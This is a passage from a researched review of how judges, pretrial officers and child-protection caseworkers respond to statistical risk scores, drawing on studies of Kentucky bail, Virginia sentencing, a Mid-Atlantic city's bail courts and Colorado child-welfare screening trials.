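The legislature set its threshold far from existing practice. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail in 32 percent of cases. The new recommendation covered 90 percent. To match the judges, the state would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. With a threshold of 2, judges would have looked too lenient on the same scores.

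Albright measured the effect in two ways. The first, a differences-in-differences design, compares the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. If something else had made judges more lenient in June 2011, high-risk defendants should have benefited too. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from a starting level of 31 percent. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Albright had less than three months of data from before the law to check this.

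The other design uses only defendants close to the threshold. Someone with 13 points poses almost the same risk as someone with 14, but only the defendant with 13 got the recommendation. A simple comparison of the two would still mislead, because the judge also heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and because defendants just above the line were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences already existed before June 2011, so Albright measured how much the gap in lenient bail at the threshold changed after the law.

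| Gap in lenient bail between neighbouring scores | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high line, where the advice now stops | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low/moderate line, where the advice is the same on both sides | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The bottom row accounts for the possibility that some judges began hearing the risk level only in June 2011, when the law made discussing it compulsory. That change could explain part of the 6.2 points. At the line between low and moderate, the recommendation was the same on both sides, so any growth in the gap there should come from judges hearing the level more often. The gap before the law was 80 percent of its later size, which implies that judges were already using the level in about 80 percent of cases. Albright calculated from this that judges newly hearing the level could explain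 at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, leaving between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation. Because 16 percent of defendants just above the threshold received lenient bail, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

Albright also looked at defendants charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without the label that they were low risk, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent. The law ran to about 150 pages, and its other changes might explain some of the rise. For instance, it directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright removed those cases from the sample.

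### Why advice works when it adds no information

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a visible mistake. If a judge releases someone without money bail and that person is rearrested, people will say the judge was too soft. If the judge demands money and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can show that the defendant would have behaved well. A judge who fears criticism therefore has a reason to demand money even from defendants who would probably cause no trouble.

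Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how advice can change this. Suppose a defendant has a 0.3 chance of misconduct, and the judge's loss from being blamed for a wrong release is 10. The expected loss from release is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Suppose also that the defendant has a 0.5 chance of being unable to pay money bail, and the judge's loss from jailing someone is 4. The expected loss from money bail is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Since this is lower, the judge sets money bail.

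Now the state recommends release. If the defendant is rearrested, the judge can say the decision followed the state's advice, which cuts the blame from 10 to 6. The expected blame for release is now 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, which is below 2, so the judge releases the defendant.

The advice doesn't change the defendant's risk, but it raises the cut-off below which the judge would release someone, from a 0.2 chance of misconduct (2 divided by 10) to about 0.33 (2 divided by 6). The state has changed the decision for everyone between those two cut-offs without ordering the judge to do anything.

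Conversely, a judge who releases someone against advice to detain takes on extra blame if the release goes wrong. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a person freed on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

The Kentucky data are evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk, but they do not measure blame directly, so other explanations remain possible. Judges may have taken the recommendation as the legislature's view of how to use bail, or may have found it slightly easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. For ICE officers, who answer to a team supervisor, obedience may explain more than fear of blame does. If officials follow advice because it protects them from blame, teaching them about the tool's error rate will probably do little to make them use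 their own judgment.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, develop a similar theory, in which a recommendation changes what the decision-maker wants as well as what they believe. In their model, people respond too strongly to advice. They suggest that designers make recommendations less cautious and withhold them when the algorithm is least certain. In a bail court, that would mean fewer warnings against release and no advice in the closest cases.

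A designer who knows how officials respond to advice can go further and adjust it to get a particular decision. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) is about choosing recommendations that bring a human's final decision as close as possible to an ideal one. The best recommendation may differ from the ideal decision. In an invented example, decisions run from 0 (harshest) to 1 (most lenient), and a judge who would choose 0.2 alone always settles halfway between that and the advice. A designer who wants 0.5 should recommend 0.8. The judge makes the final decision and may feel independent after rejecting much of the software's advice.

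Somebody still has to decide what counts as ideal, and that decision may leave the affected person better or worse off. Kentucky's legislature used its recommendation to get more people out of jail, while ICE's headquarters changed its software so that fewer people could leave detention. *Decision-aid or Controller?* also considers a judge who suspects manipulation and adjusts for it, which turns the advice into a game between judge and designer. The judge can do this only by knowing that the advice differs from the designer's real estimate.

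## What do judges do with a risk score?

Albright found that Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the state advised it, but any of them could still reject the advice by giving a two-word reason. Judges in most American courts that use risk scores can also reject the advice, and often do. Whether this helps or hurts a defendant depends on what the judge noticed that the tool left out and on how good the score was.

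### How well the tools predict

Three tools come up repeatedly in the research. Courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide whether to release someone before trial. It adds up points for nine factors, such as earlier violent convictions, and doesn't require an interview with the defendant. COMPAS, sold by the company Equivant, uses up to 136 pieces of information about a person. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing, even though Equivant publishes little about the formula. Virginia built its own score for sentencing people convicted of felonies.

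All three are simple. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to a weighted sum. The review found only one authority, Pennsylvania's parole board, that used machine learning to predict crime. The findings below therefore concern weighted checklists, and a judge might respond quite differently to an AI model that argues for a decision in prose.

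Researchers usually measure how well a tool predicts by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1. Six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, so they ranked such pairs correctly about two times in three. The larger studies of sentencing tools found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. Few studies check whether about 10 percent of the people with a predicted risk of 10 percent reoffend.

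COMPAS gets about 65 percent of its predictions right. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that people with no expertise in criminal justice do about as well. But the comparison favors the people, because the volunteers in the experiment behind it were told after each guess whether they had been right. Volunteers in other experiments got no such feedback, which judges seldom get either, and did considerably worse.

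The tools predict what police and courts record, usually a new arrest or conviction, rather than crime itself. ProPublica, which published the COMPAS data in 2016, found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Critics of that analysis answered that more Black defendants had earlier arrests, which predict new ones. No tool can equalise every kind of error between two groups whose recorded reoffending rates differ. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute those recorded rates, because reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. In their analysis of the COMPAS data, models of this type widened the racial gap already in the records.

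### Virginia's score and the young

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free enough prison beds, it set out to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and it had a new sentencing commission design a score to pick them. The commission launched the score statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who would otherwise face jail or prison under the state's guidelines.

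A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for factors such as age, sex, criminal record, employment and marital status to predict a new felony conviction within three years. If the total fell below a cut-off, the cover sheet sent to the judge had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off score with people just above it, as Albright did in Kentucky. Those just below it, who were recommended for diversion from jail or prison, were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they followed the recommendation to divert in only 44 percent of cases.

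Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing sentences before and after the launch, using offenders the tool did not cover to account for other changes in those years. The share of people going to jail or prison did not change. Sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. The state had designed the tool only to make sentences more lenient, but judges apparently treated a missing tick as a reason to be harsher.

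Reoffending did not fall either. The estimates show a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. This is puzzling, because crime should have dropped if judges had imprisoned more dangerous people in place of safer ones. Prison did not cancel the benefit by making people more likely to reoffend, since those whom judges imprisoned because of the cut-off committed fewer crimes for up to seven years.

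The judges' treatment of young people explains at least part of it. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only nine. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the view that immature people are less to blame for what they do, so judges were reluctant to imprison many of the people with high scores. After courts began using the tool, defendants under 23 became four percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences rose by about 12 percent, both relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 percent.

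Judges also seemed to rely on the score less over time. The journal version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) again reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Its simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the score, fewer people would have been incarcerated overall, but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

A second Virginia tool, for sex offenders, could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, by 50, 100 or 300 percent. Yet after its launch, people convicted of rape became five percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by roughly a quarter. The tool gave judges a ranking but no probabilities, so it is very unlikely to have taught them that rapists were less dangerous than they had thought. Several judges said in interviews that a low score gave them a second opinion to point to if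 a lenient sentence went wrong, which fits the theory that advice works by reducing blame.

Almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often agreed on the sentence as part of the deal. Some of the leniency and indifference to the score attributed to judges must therefore have come from prosecutors.

### The randomised trial

In studies that compare the years before and after a tool's launch, other changes in the same period can always distort the result. A randomised trial avoids this because only chance decides which cases get the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first such trial in working courts, which tested the PSA on 1,891 cases. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time. Receiving it did not significantly change how often judges were lenient with people who went on to reoffend,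 or strict with people who would not have. The result was the same when the cases were split by sex or race.

The 70 percent agreement rate is a poor measure of influence, because judges would have agreed with much of the assessment without seeing it. The trial also doesn't rule out a small effect. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial large enough to be informative, and they conclude that such tools have so far had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing.

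Judges might not have made better decisions by following the PSA more often. One analysis of the trial found that the PSA's recommendations misclassified more people than the decisions of judges who worked without it. In particular, following the recommendations would have meant cash bail for more people who did not need it.

### When judges overrule the algorithm

In another city, the algorithm did better than most of the judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for the roughly 16 percent of defendants who score 6 for new arrest and release for everyone else, often on condition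 that they check in with the pretrial agency.

The judge receives these scores in a report prepared by a pretrial officer, along with facts the algorithm does not use, such as details of the charge, the defendant's address and the officer's comments. Most judges make up their minds from the report before the hearing starts. The defendant then appears by video from jail for less than five minutes.

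Judges overrode the tool's recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They released 54 percent of the people it recommended detaining, and 12 percent of those it recommended releasing stayed in jail. Because the tool recommended release far more often than detention, slightly more than half of all overrides went against the defendant. Some of these defendants were in jail because they could not pay the bail the judge had set.

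Evaluating the overrides requires knowing how the defendants would have behaved if the algorithm had decided alone. The court finds out whether released defendants commit what researchers call misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends, but nobody finds out what detained defendants would have done if released.

In an invented example, a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 commit misconduct, a rate of 15 percent. An algorithm releasing the same number would pick the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 70 of those 80, and eight of them committed misconduct. The judge detained the other ten, so we don't know how they would have behaved. The algorithm's rate would be 10 percent (8 of 80) if all ten had behaved well and 22.5 percent (18 of 80) if all ten had committed misconduct, so it could be better or much worse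 than the judge's. When Angelova and colleagues filled the gaps in the real data with the most and least favourable guesses, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

The researchers avoided the problem by using the court's rota, which assigns defendants who arrive at the same time to judges more or less at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of people. Some judges release almost everyone with a low score, so their records cover almost all of that group.

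Suppose that, among defendants with scores as low as the 80 in the example, judges who release 90 percent see a misconduct rate of 11.5 percent, and judges who release 95 percent see a rate of 12 percent. If that trend continues, a judge who releases all of them would see a rate of 12.5 percent. The 80 defendants the algorithm would have released would therefore have produced 10 cases of misconduct, compared with 12 among the 80 the judge released. By departing from the algorithm's ranking, the judge raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points, from 12.5 to 15 percent.

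Any comparison of misconduct under judges and under the algorithm has to hold the number of releases constant. A strict judge may see less misconduct than a lenient one just by releasing fewer people, and how strict to be is a question of values, not skill. Judges who rank people as the algorithm does but use a different cutoff for release perform exactly as well as it does on this measure, however often they override it.

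The judges did worse than the algorithm by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which raised misconduct by 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. Nearly 70 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although the margin of error on that figure is wide. About 15.9 percent of the defendants the judges released committed misconduct, while the estimated rate if they had released everybody is 14.7 percent, so the people they detained must on average have been less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released.

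These results depend on extending the line correctly. Angelova and colleagues also extended it only as far as the most lenient real judge and made the assumption least favourable to the algorithm beyond that point. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The pattern held when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent arrests. It also held when they weighted each offence by its cost to society, so the judges were not trading many minor failures for fewer serious ones.

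### What the better judges did

About 10 percent of the judges beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too uncertain to identify which ones, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the rest. A few in the better group may not have beaten it. But a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well, so the difference was not just luck.

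The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for people with similar recorded facts. Years of experience, sex, race, party and legal training made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the better group. The only background that did was police work, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both predict misconduct.

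The weaker judges also set money bail more often, by about 10 percentage points for people with the same score, and did particularly badly when they set it. The report does not include what a defendant can afford, so they were guessing. The better judges more often ordered supervision, treatment for drugs or alcohol, or no contact with the victim. If such conditions keep people out of trouble, part of the better judges' advantage came from helping defendants rather than from predicting their behaviour.

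After a judge heard the case of a person arrested for murder or another very serious violent crime while on release, the judge's release rate fell by about five percentage points over the next four shifts. The effect then wore off. Such a case has almost no bearing on the risk posed by the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. The drop came from the weaker judges and affected non-white defendants, whose chance of release fell by 10 percentage points, while that of white defendants hardly changed.

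Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the weaker ones gave more weight to a defendant's race when setting money bail, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and finances. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be racially fairer than it, measured by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who would behave equally well if released.

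### Scores that judges cite when it suits them

Court records don't show how judges thought about the score. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban US courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Most of the judges knew the scores could contain errors but still relied on them selectively.

The judges leaned on the score most when they were short of time. One described opening the file of a defendant who was already in the courtroom and going straight to the score. Another found very high and very low scores helpful and middling ones useless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of automation bias in the field studies, partly because reliance on Virginia's score faded over time. But an average can hide hurried decisions in which nobody checks the score.

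Judges set the score aside when it conflicted with their own view of the case. One ignored a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score came from a long and old criminal record. The same judge interrupted a public defender who was citing a client's low score, and ordered detention because the client had carried a gun with an extended magazine. The tool did not take weapons into account. Both decisions are defensible, and in both the judge decided what counted as risk.

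Judges also used the score to protect themselves from political blame. In one county they spoke of a "newspaper rule," meaning they did not want to read about today's decision in tomorrow's paper. One judge admitted to citing the score to justify releasing someone the victim wanted locked up. Esthappan heard judges open hearings by announcing that a validated assessment guided their decisions. When they wanted to depart from it, they said "despite" the score and gave a brief moral reason. This matches Albright's account of blame, since judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score advised.

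These are judges' own accounts, and people seldom describe their own decisions accurately. But the accounts agree with the court records on one point, which is that judges seem to use the score as one more argument when it helps.

### Scores that staff adjust before a judge sees them

The score itself depends partly on discretion. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around the American pretrial system, 48 of them in Virginia. Virginia's pretrial agencies use a different score from the one used at sentencing, and the agencies' officers collect some of the information for it by interviewing defendants in jail.

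Officers answer the form's questions differently. To decide whether a defendant had a job, one officer counted any kind of work for at least 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same office required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. To decide whether a defendant had a history of drug abuse, one officer looked for convictions, treatment or failed tests, while another relied on what the defendant said in conversation. A defendant can move from "release" to "detain" depending on which officer fills in the form.

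Some officers adjust the answers on purpose. One told Riley about changing these two answers when a defendant was close to the cut-off, to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes keeping the new answers. The report to the judge lists the officer's final answers and the recommendation. If the judge follows that recommendation, a researcher will count the judge as following the algorithm, even though the officer decided what it would recommend.

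Officers can also override the recommendation openly, with a written reason. State guidelines ask them to do this in no more than 15 percent of cases. Officers who want to go further can leave the recommendation unchanged and describe "aggravating" circumstances in a note to the court, which does not count towards the limit. In places without a formal override, staff have created their own. The head of one agency built a good relationship with the local judges and added a narrative to every file.

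Some officers said they overrode the score for the defendant's sake, for example by recommending jail for a homeless heroin user who they feared would die outside. Others did so to protect themselves. One officer never recommended release for people accused of sexual offences against children, whatever their score, because of how it would look. Another recommended against bond in rape cases and left it to the judge to disagree, so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers suggested an override in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always to detain.

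Jail staff can also affect whether a defendant gets a score. Some pretrial officers suspected that guards falsely reported defendants as having refused the interview because the guards didn't want to arrange it. Without the interview, a defendant has no score, and a public defender said that the court holds the apparent refusal against the client.

Some places leave less room for this. In Kentucky, state-run call centres calculate the scores with a tool that needs no interview. But the state's officers also write reports for judges on each defendant's finances, record and drug use, which they can use to influence the decision.

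### Should courts allow fewer overrides?

If nine in ten judges do worse than the algorithm, it seems to follow that courts should let them override it less. The argument is strong for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. Judges there may legally consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so a judge who predicts this risk badly cannot justify the decisions by another lawful aim. Automating the decisions at the judges' current release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year.

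The court could instead use the same finding to release more people. If it released everyone, about 1,950 more people a year would go home, and the misconduct rate among those released would be slightly lower than it is now. The number of offences would still rise, because more people would be free to commit them. Defendants would benefit much more from this use than from the first, which offers them no obvious gain.

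Limiting overrides would also restrict the judges who beat the algorithm, and the court cannot reliably tell them from those who don't. The finding also comes from one tool in one city. In the randomised trial, judges working alone did better than the PSA, so a rule that forced them to follow it would have made decisions worse. A court would have to compare its own tool with its own judges before limiting overrides.

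Critics may object that if police arrest some people more readily than others, part of the algorithm's advantage could come from predicting where the police will go. But the judges also did badly on missed court dates, which depend much less on policing. The objection is stronger against always following the tool, because a court that did so would detain people in proportion to how heavily the police had watched them.

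Mercy might also explain some of judges' apparent mistakes in bail decisions. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges dislike jailing teenagers and young adults even where the law tells them to consider only risk, and that earlier studies therefore overstated how badly judges predict. Angelova and colleagues tested a similar explanation. If judges were only being lenient toward the young, they should do about as well as the algorithm among defendants of similar age. But in every group the researchers examined, whether defined by age, race, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

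The argument for fewer overrides is much weaker at sentencing. A sentence may lawfully reflect what the person deserves, how much they were to blame, the chance that they will change and the danger they pose. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit decisions with several legitimate aims. A Virginia judge who gave a short sentence to a 20-year-old with a high score made a mistake only if the sentence's sole purpose was to prevent new crimes. If the state had made the recommendations binding, a points table that statisticians built to predict reconviction would have determined how much youth should affect blame.

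Still, not every departure from the score was merciful. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score. In the courts that relied most on the tool, the racial gap in sentences grew after it was introduced. Judges also rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations for diversion, so many low-scoring people went to jail or prison.

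A state could let judges freely be more lenient than the tool recommends but require strong reasons for being harsher. That would have protected the young Virginians whom judges spared and the low-scoring adults whom they did not spare. It would not address the racial gap in leniency, and the public would bear the risk when a lenient judge was wrong. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants whom judges released against the tool's advice were about 15 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with it.

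Any limit on overrides may also just move the discretion elsewhere. Virginia's pretrial officers met the 15 percent rule by writing notes instead of overrides, and a judge under a similar rule could set bail that the defendant cannot pay.

### What this means for a defendant

A bail decision depends a good deal on which magistrate is on duty. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Most magistrates followed a few simple rules of their own, based on factors such as age and past warrants. In similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. Judges in general may be more lenient toward young defendants, but one pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged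 24 or younger.

A common score should reduce this lottery, but only to the extent that judges follow it and officers fill it in consistently, and neither happens reliably. The judge's freedom to override the score is mostly a danger to defendants with low scores, but it may be the only protection for those whose high scores come from youth or an old record.

Defendants also get little chance to influence how the judge uses that freedom. They know the facts about themselves that the better judges weighed, such as addiction, illness and money. But in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges seldom ask defendants anything at the hearing, and public defenders say little. The judge has usually decided by then, based on a report that does not include how much bail the defendant can pay.

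## What do caseworkers do with a risk score?

Caseworkers who decide whether to investigate a family have more reason than bail judges to depart from a risk score. The law requires them to determine whether a new report describes abuse or neglect, and the score might not take that report into account.

### What goes into the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a tool that a large Colorado county tested from November 2020. Rhema Vaithianathan's team, which also built Allegheny's tool, built it from about 500,000 records of children reported to Colorado's child protection agencies between 2010 and 2014. For each child, the team had several hundred facts, such as earlier reports about people in the household, and knew whether the child had entered foster care within two years.

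The team then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a child, and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). They used a variant called LASSO, which penalises large weights and so reduces the weights of unhelpful facts to zero. Most of the tool's predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection.

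In an example with invented weights, every child starts at −4, each earlier report adds 0.3, and an earlier stay in foster care adds 1.2. A boy with four earlier reports and one stay in care has a total of −4 + 1.2 + 1.2 = −1.6, which gives a probability of 17 percent. A girl with no record stays at −4, or about 2 percent. If a teacher now reports that the boy came to school without a coat and the girl came with a burn, neither probability changes, because the score counts only earlier reports and stays in care.

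The tool does not use the new report, partly because the text of incoming reports never reaches the state servers that calculate the scores. The agency also deliberately limited the tool's information so that workers would keep using their own expertise. Managers trained them with examples of when to disregard the tool. Workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record. They should not investigate a family with a long record if the new allegation would not count as abuse or neglect under state law.

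The choice of what to predict also affects how much a caseworker can learn from a score. Allegheny's first version predicted new reports as well as removals. Allegheny County DHS explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

The Colorado tool has an AUC of 0.76, so it ranks a child who later enters foster care above one who does not about three times in four. That is slightly above Allegheny's 0.72 and the bail tools' 0.64 to 0.73. The score also predicted hospital visits of kinds doctors associate with maltreatment, even though the developers had no hospital records. This partly answers the objection that the tool predicts only what the agency will do, although poverty may raise both hospital visits and contact with the agency.

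### Teams that explain the score away

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues transcribed 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see a score. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, going through the family's history, reading the report and discussing it. Teams with access to the score opened it only after reaching a view.

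The researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions. If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a link at least this strong 72 percent of the time. They found only two reports where a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker argued that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a single investigation.

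When the score matched the team's view, caseworkers took it as confirmation. The researchers never saw anyone question such a score, so a wrong score that matched a wrong decision would have gone unchallenged.

Scores in the middle frustrated the caseworkers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. The screen also showed the chance of removal for each score, which could have helped, but the teams talked only about the number out of 20. Teams in Grimon and Mills's county did the same, although a 15 there meant a 14 percent chance of removal and a 20 meant 48 percent, so a 15 sounded much closer to the top than it was.

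When caseworkers disagreed with the score, they usually blamed the tool. They said it gave too much weight to old events and missed recent ones, such as a divorce that had set off a parent's drinking. They also thought it weighted alcohol too heavily and took no account of the family's circumstances. For example, one team closed a neglect report with a score of 19 because the boy did not seem malnourished, had soap to wash with and had got home from school safely. Teams closed four other reports because social workers or counsellors were already involved with the families.

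Many of these reasons are good, because the tool does not have the new report. Others came from misunderstanding the tool. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the Douglas tool did not use those records. Some admitted they had not read the training material. An official who misunderstands what goes into a score may count the same fact twice, or dismiss a high score by attributing it to facts the tool did not use.

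The transcripts come from one county in the tool's first months, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. In a larger trial in Douglas County, caseworkers who could see scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no more likely to close low-risk ones. The pandemic disrupted that trial, which was too small to show whether children were any safer.

### Morning and afternoon teams

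Another large county in the western United States introduced a tool of this kind in December 2021. Its computer system could show the score to teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this accidental split to compare the teams' decisions. They concluded that teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the low-risk cases they did take on to a less formal track. Decisions on high-risk reports did not change. The effects faded over time, although workers opened the tool more often. Workers may have learned from the tool or stopped caring about it.

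The screen also coloured each score, from green for very low risk to red for very high. The county never told teams how to respond to the colours. But when a report's estimated risk was just high enough to be coloured red instead of orange, teams were more likely to investigate it, and more likely to do so formally. Most other colour changes had no effect. This weakly supports Albright's finding that how an agency presents a risk affects decisions separately from the risk itself.

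The study is less solid than its abstract suggests. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, though the average score was the same. To tell whether the tool contributed to this gap, the researchers needed to know how the teams had differed before the launch. The abstract describes such a comparison, but according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made it impossible. The results also conflict on whether people reported families again more or less often after a team had used the tool. The study makes a large effect on decisions unlikely, but it is poor evidence for the direction of a small one.

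### A trial that counted hospital visits

Grimon and Mills ran a 17-month randomised trial with 4,681 children. They randomly chose whether the team could see each household's scores, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. About 170 workers took part, in teams of around five. The workers didn't have to look at the score, but their notes show that they did in at least 73 percent of cases.

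Grimon and Mills measured whether children were safer by counting hospital visits, starting 30 days after the first report. They chose hospital records because the agency's records partly reflect its own decisions. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
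|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

All six measures fell, but none of the changes meets the usual standard of a p-value below 0.05.

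The main result is that an index averaging the six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Children who entered foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than other children, so the average improvement was about a ninth of that gap. The number of children in the worst one percent fell by 60 percent.

Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index or the test on the worst one percent. Other ways of combining the measures gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.1. The trial detected no change in removals or new reports, though it was too small to detect even a large change in removals. The trial is also part of a research programme led by two of the Allegheny tool's developers. Still, in the 11 percent of cases where a team was supposed to see a score but a fault hid it, children did no better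 than those in the comparison group, as expected if the score caused the improvement.

### How a score can help without being followed

Workers with the score did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. They seem to have picked different children to investigate within each level of risk.

The evidence for this comes from the cases that teams closed. Because chance decided who got the score, the two groups of children faced the same danger at the start. Closed cases got no investigation, so any later difference between the closed cases in the two groups must come from which cases the teams closed. Children in cases closed with the score later had 0.06 standard deviations fewer worrying hospital visits, although the margin of error is wide. With the tool, investigators also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent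 without it. The investigators did not see the scores, so they had no reason to look harder.

Grimon and Mills think the score redirected the teams' attention. A team normally spends part of its few minutes piecing together a family's history, and a number that sums up that history may leave more time to ask what has changed. In the discussion notes, teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody about four percentage points more often and used more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came in harder cases, such as the half of reports whose notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear".

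This explanation is plausible, but word counts are a crude measure of thought and the differences are small. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have led the teams to think about history.

Another reason not to follow the score is that the children at highest risk may not be the ones a visit would help most. Investigators had already visited 30 percent of the children with the highest scores in the year before the new report. Another visit might have helped these children little, even though they were in the most danger, while a first visit to a family with a moderate score might have helped much more.

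### Can both findings be right?

The Colorado trial weakens what seemed the clearest result from Douglas County. In the trial, scores had almost no relationship to decisions, with or without the tool. A test like the one in Douglas County would therefore have found nothing in the trial either, even though the children apparently benefited. When decisions don't follow scores, workers may be ignoring the tool or using it to decide what to talk about.

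But the Douglas transcripts also show caseworkers defending decisions they had already made, which does not look like redirected attention. Timing may explain part of the difference between Douglas and the trial. Douglas teams opened the score after forming a view. In the trial, a worker opened it after reading the report aloud, and the team then deliberated until everyone agreed. A reminder to consider what has changed is of little use after the team has decided. Nobody has tested whether timing matters, but a county could do so cheaply by varying when the score appears.

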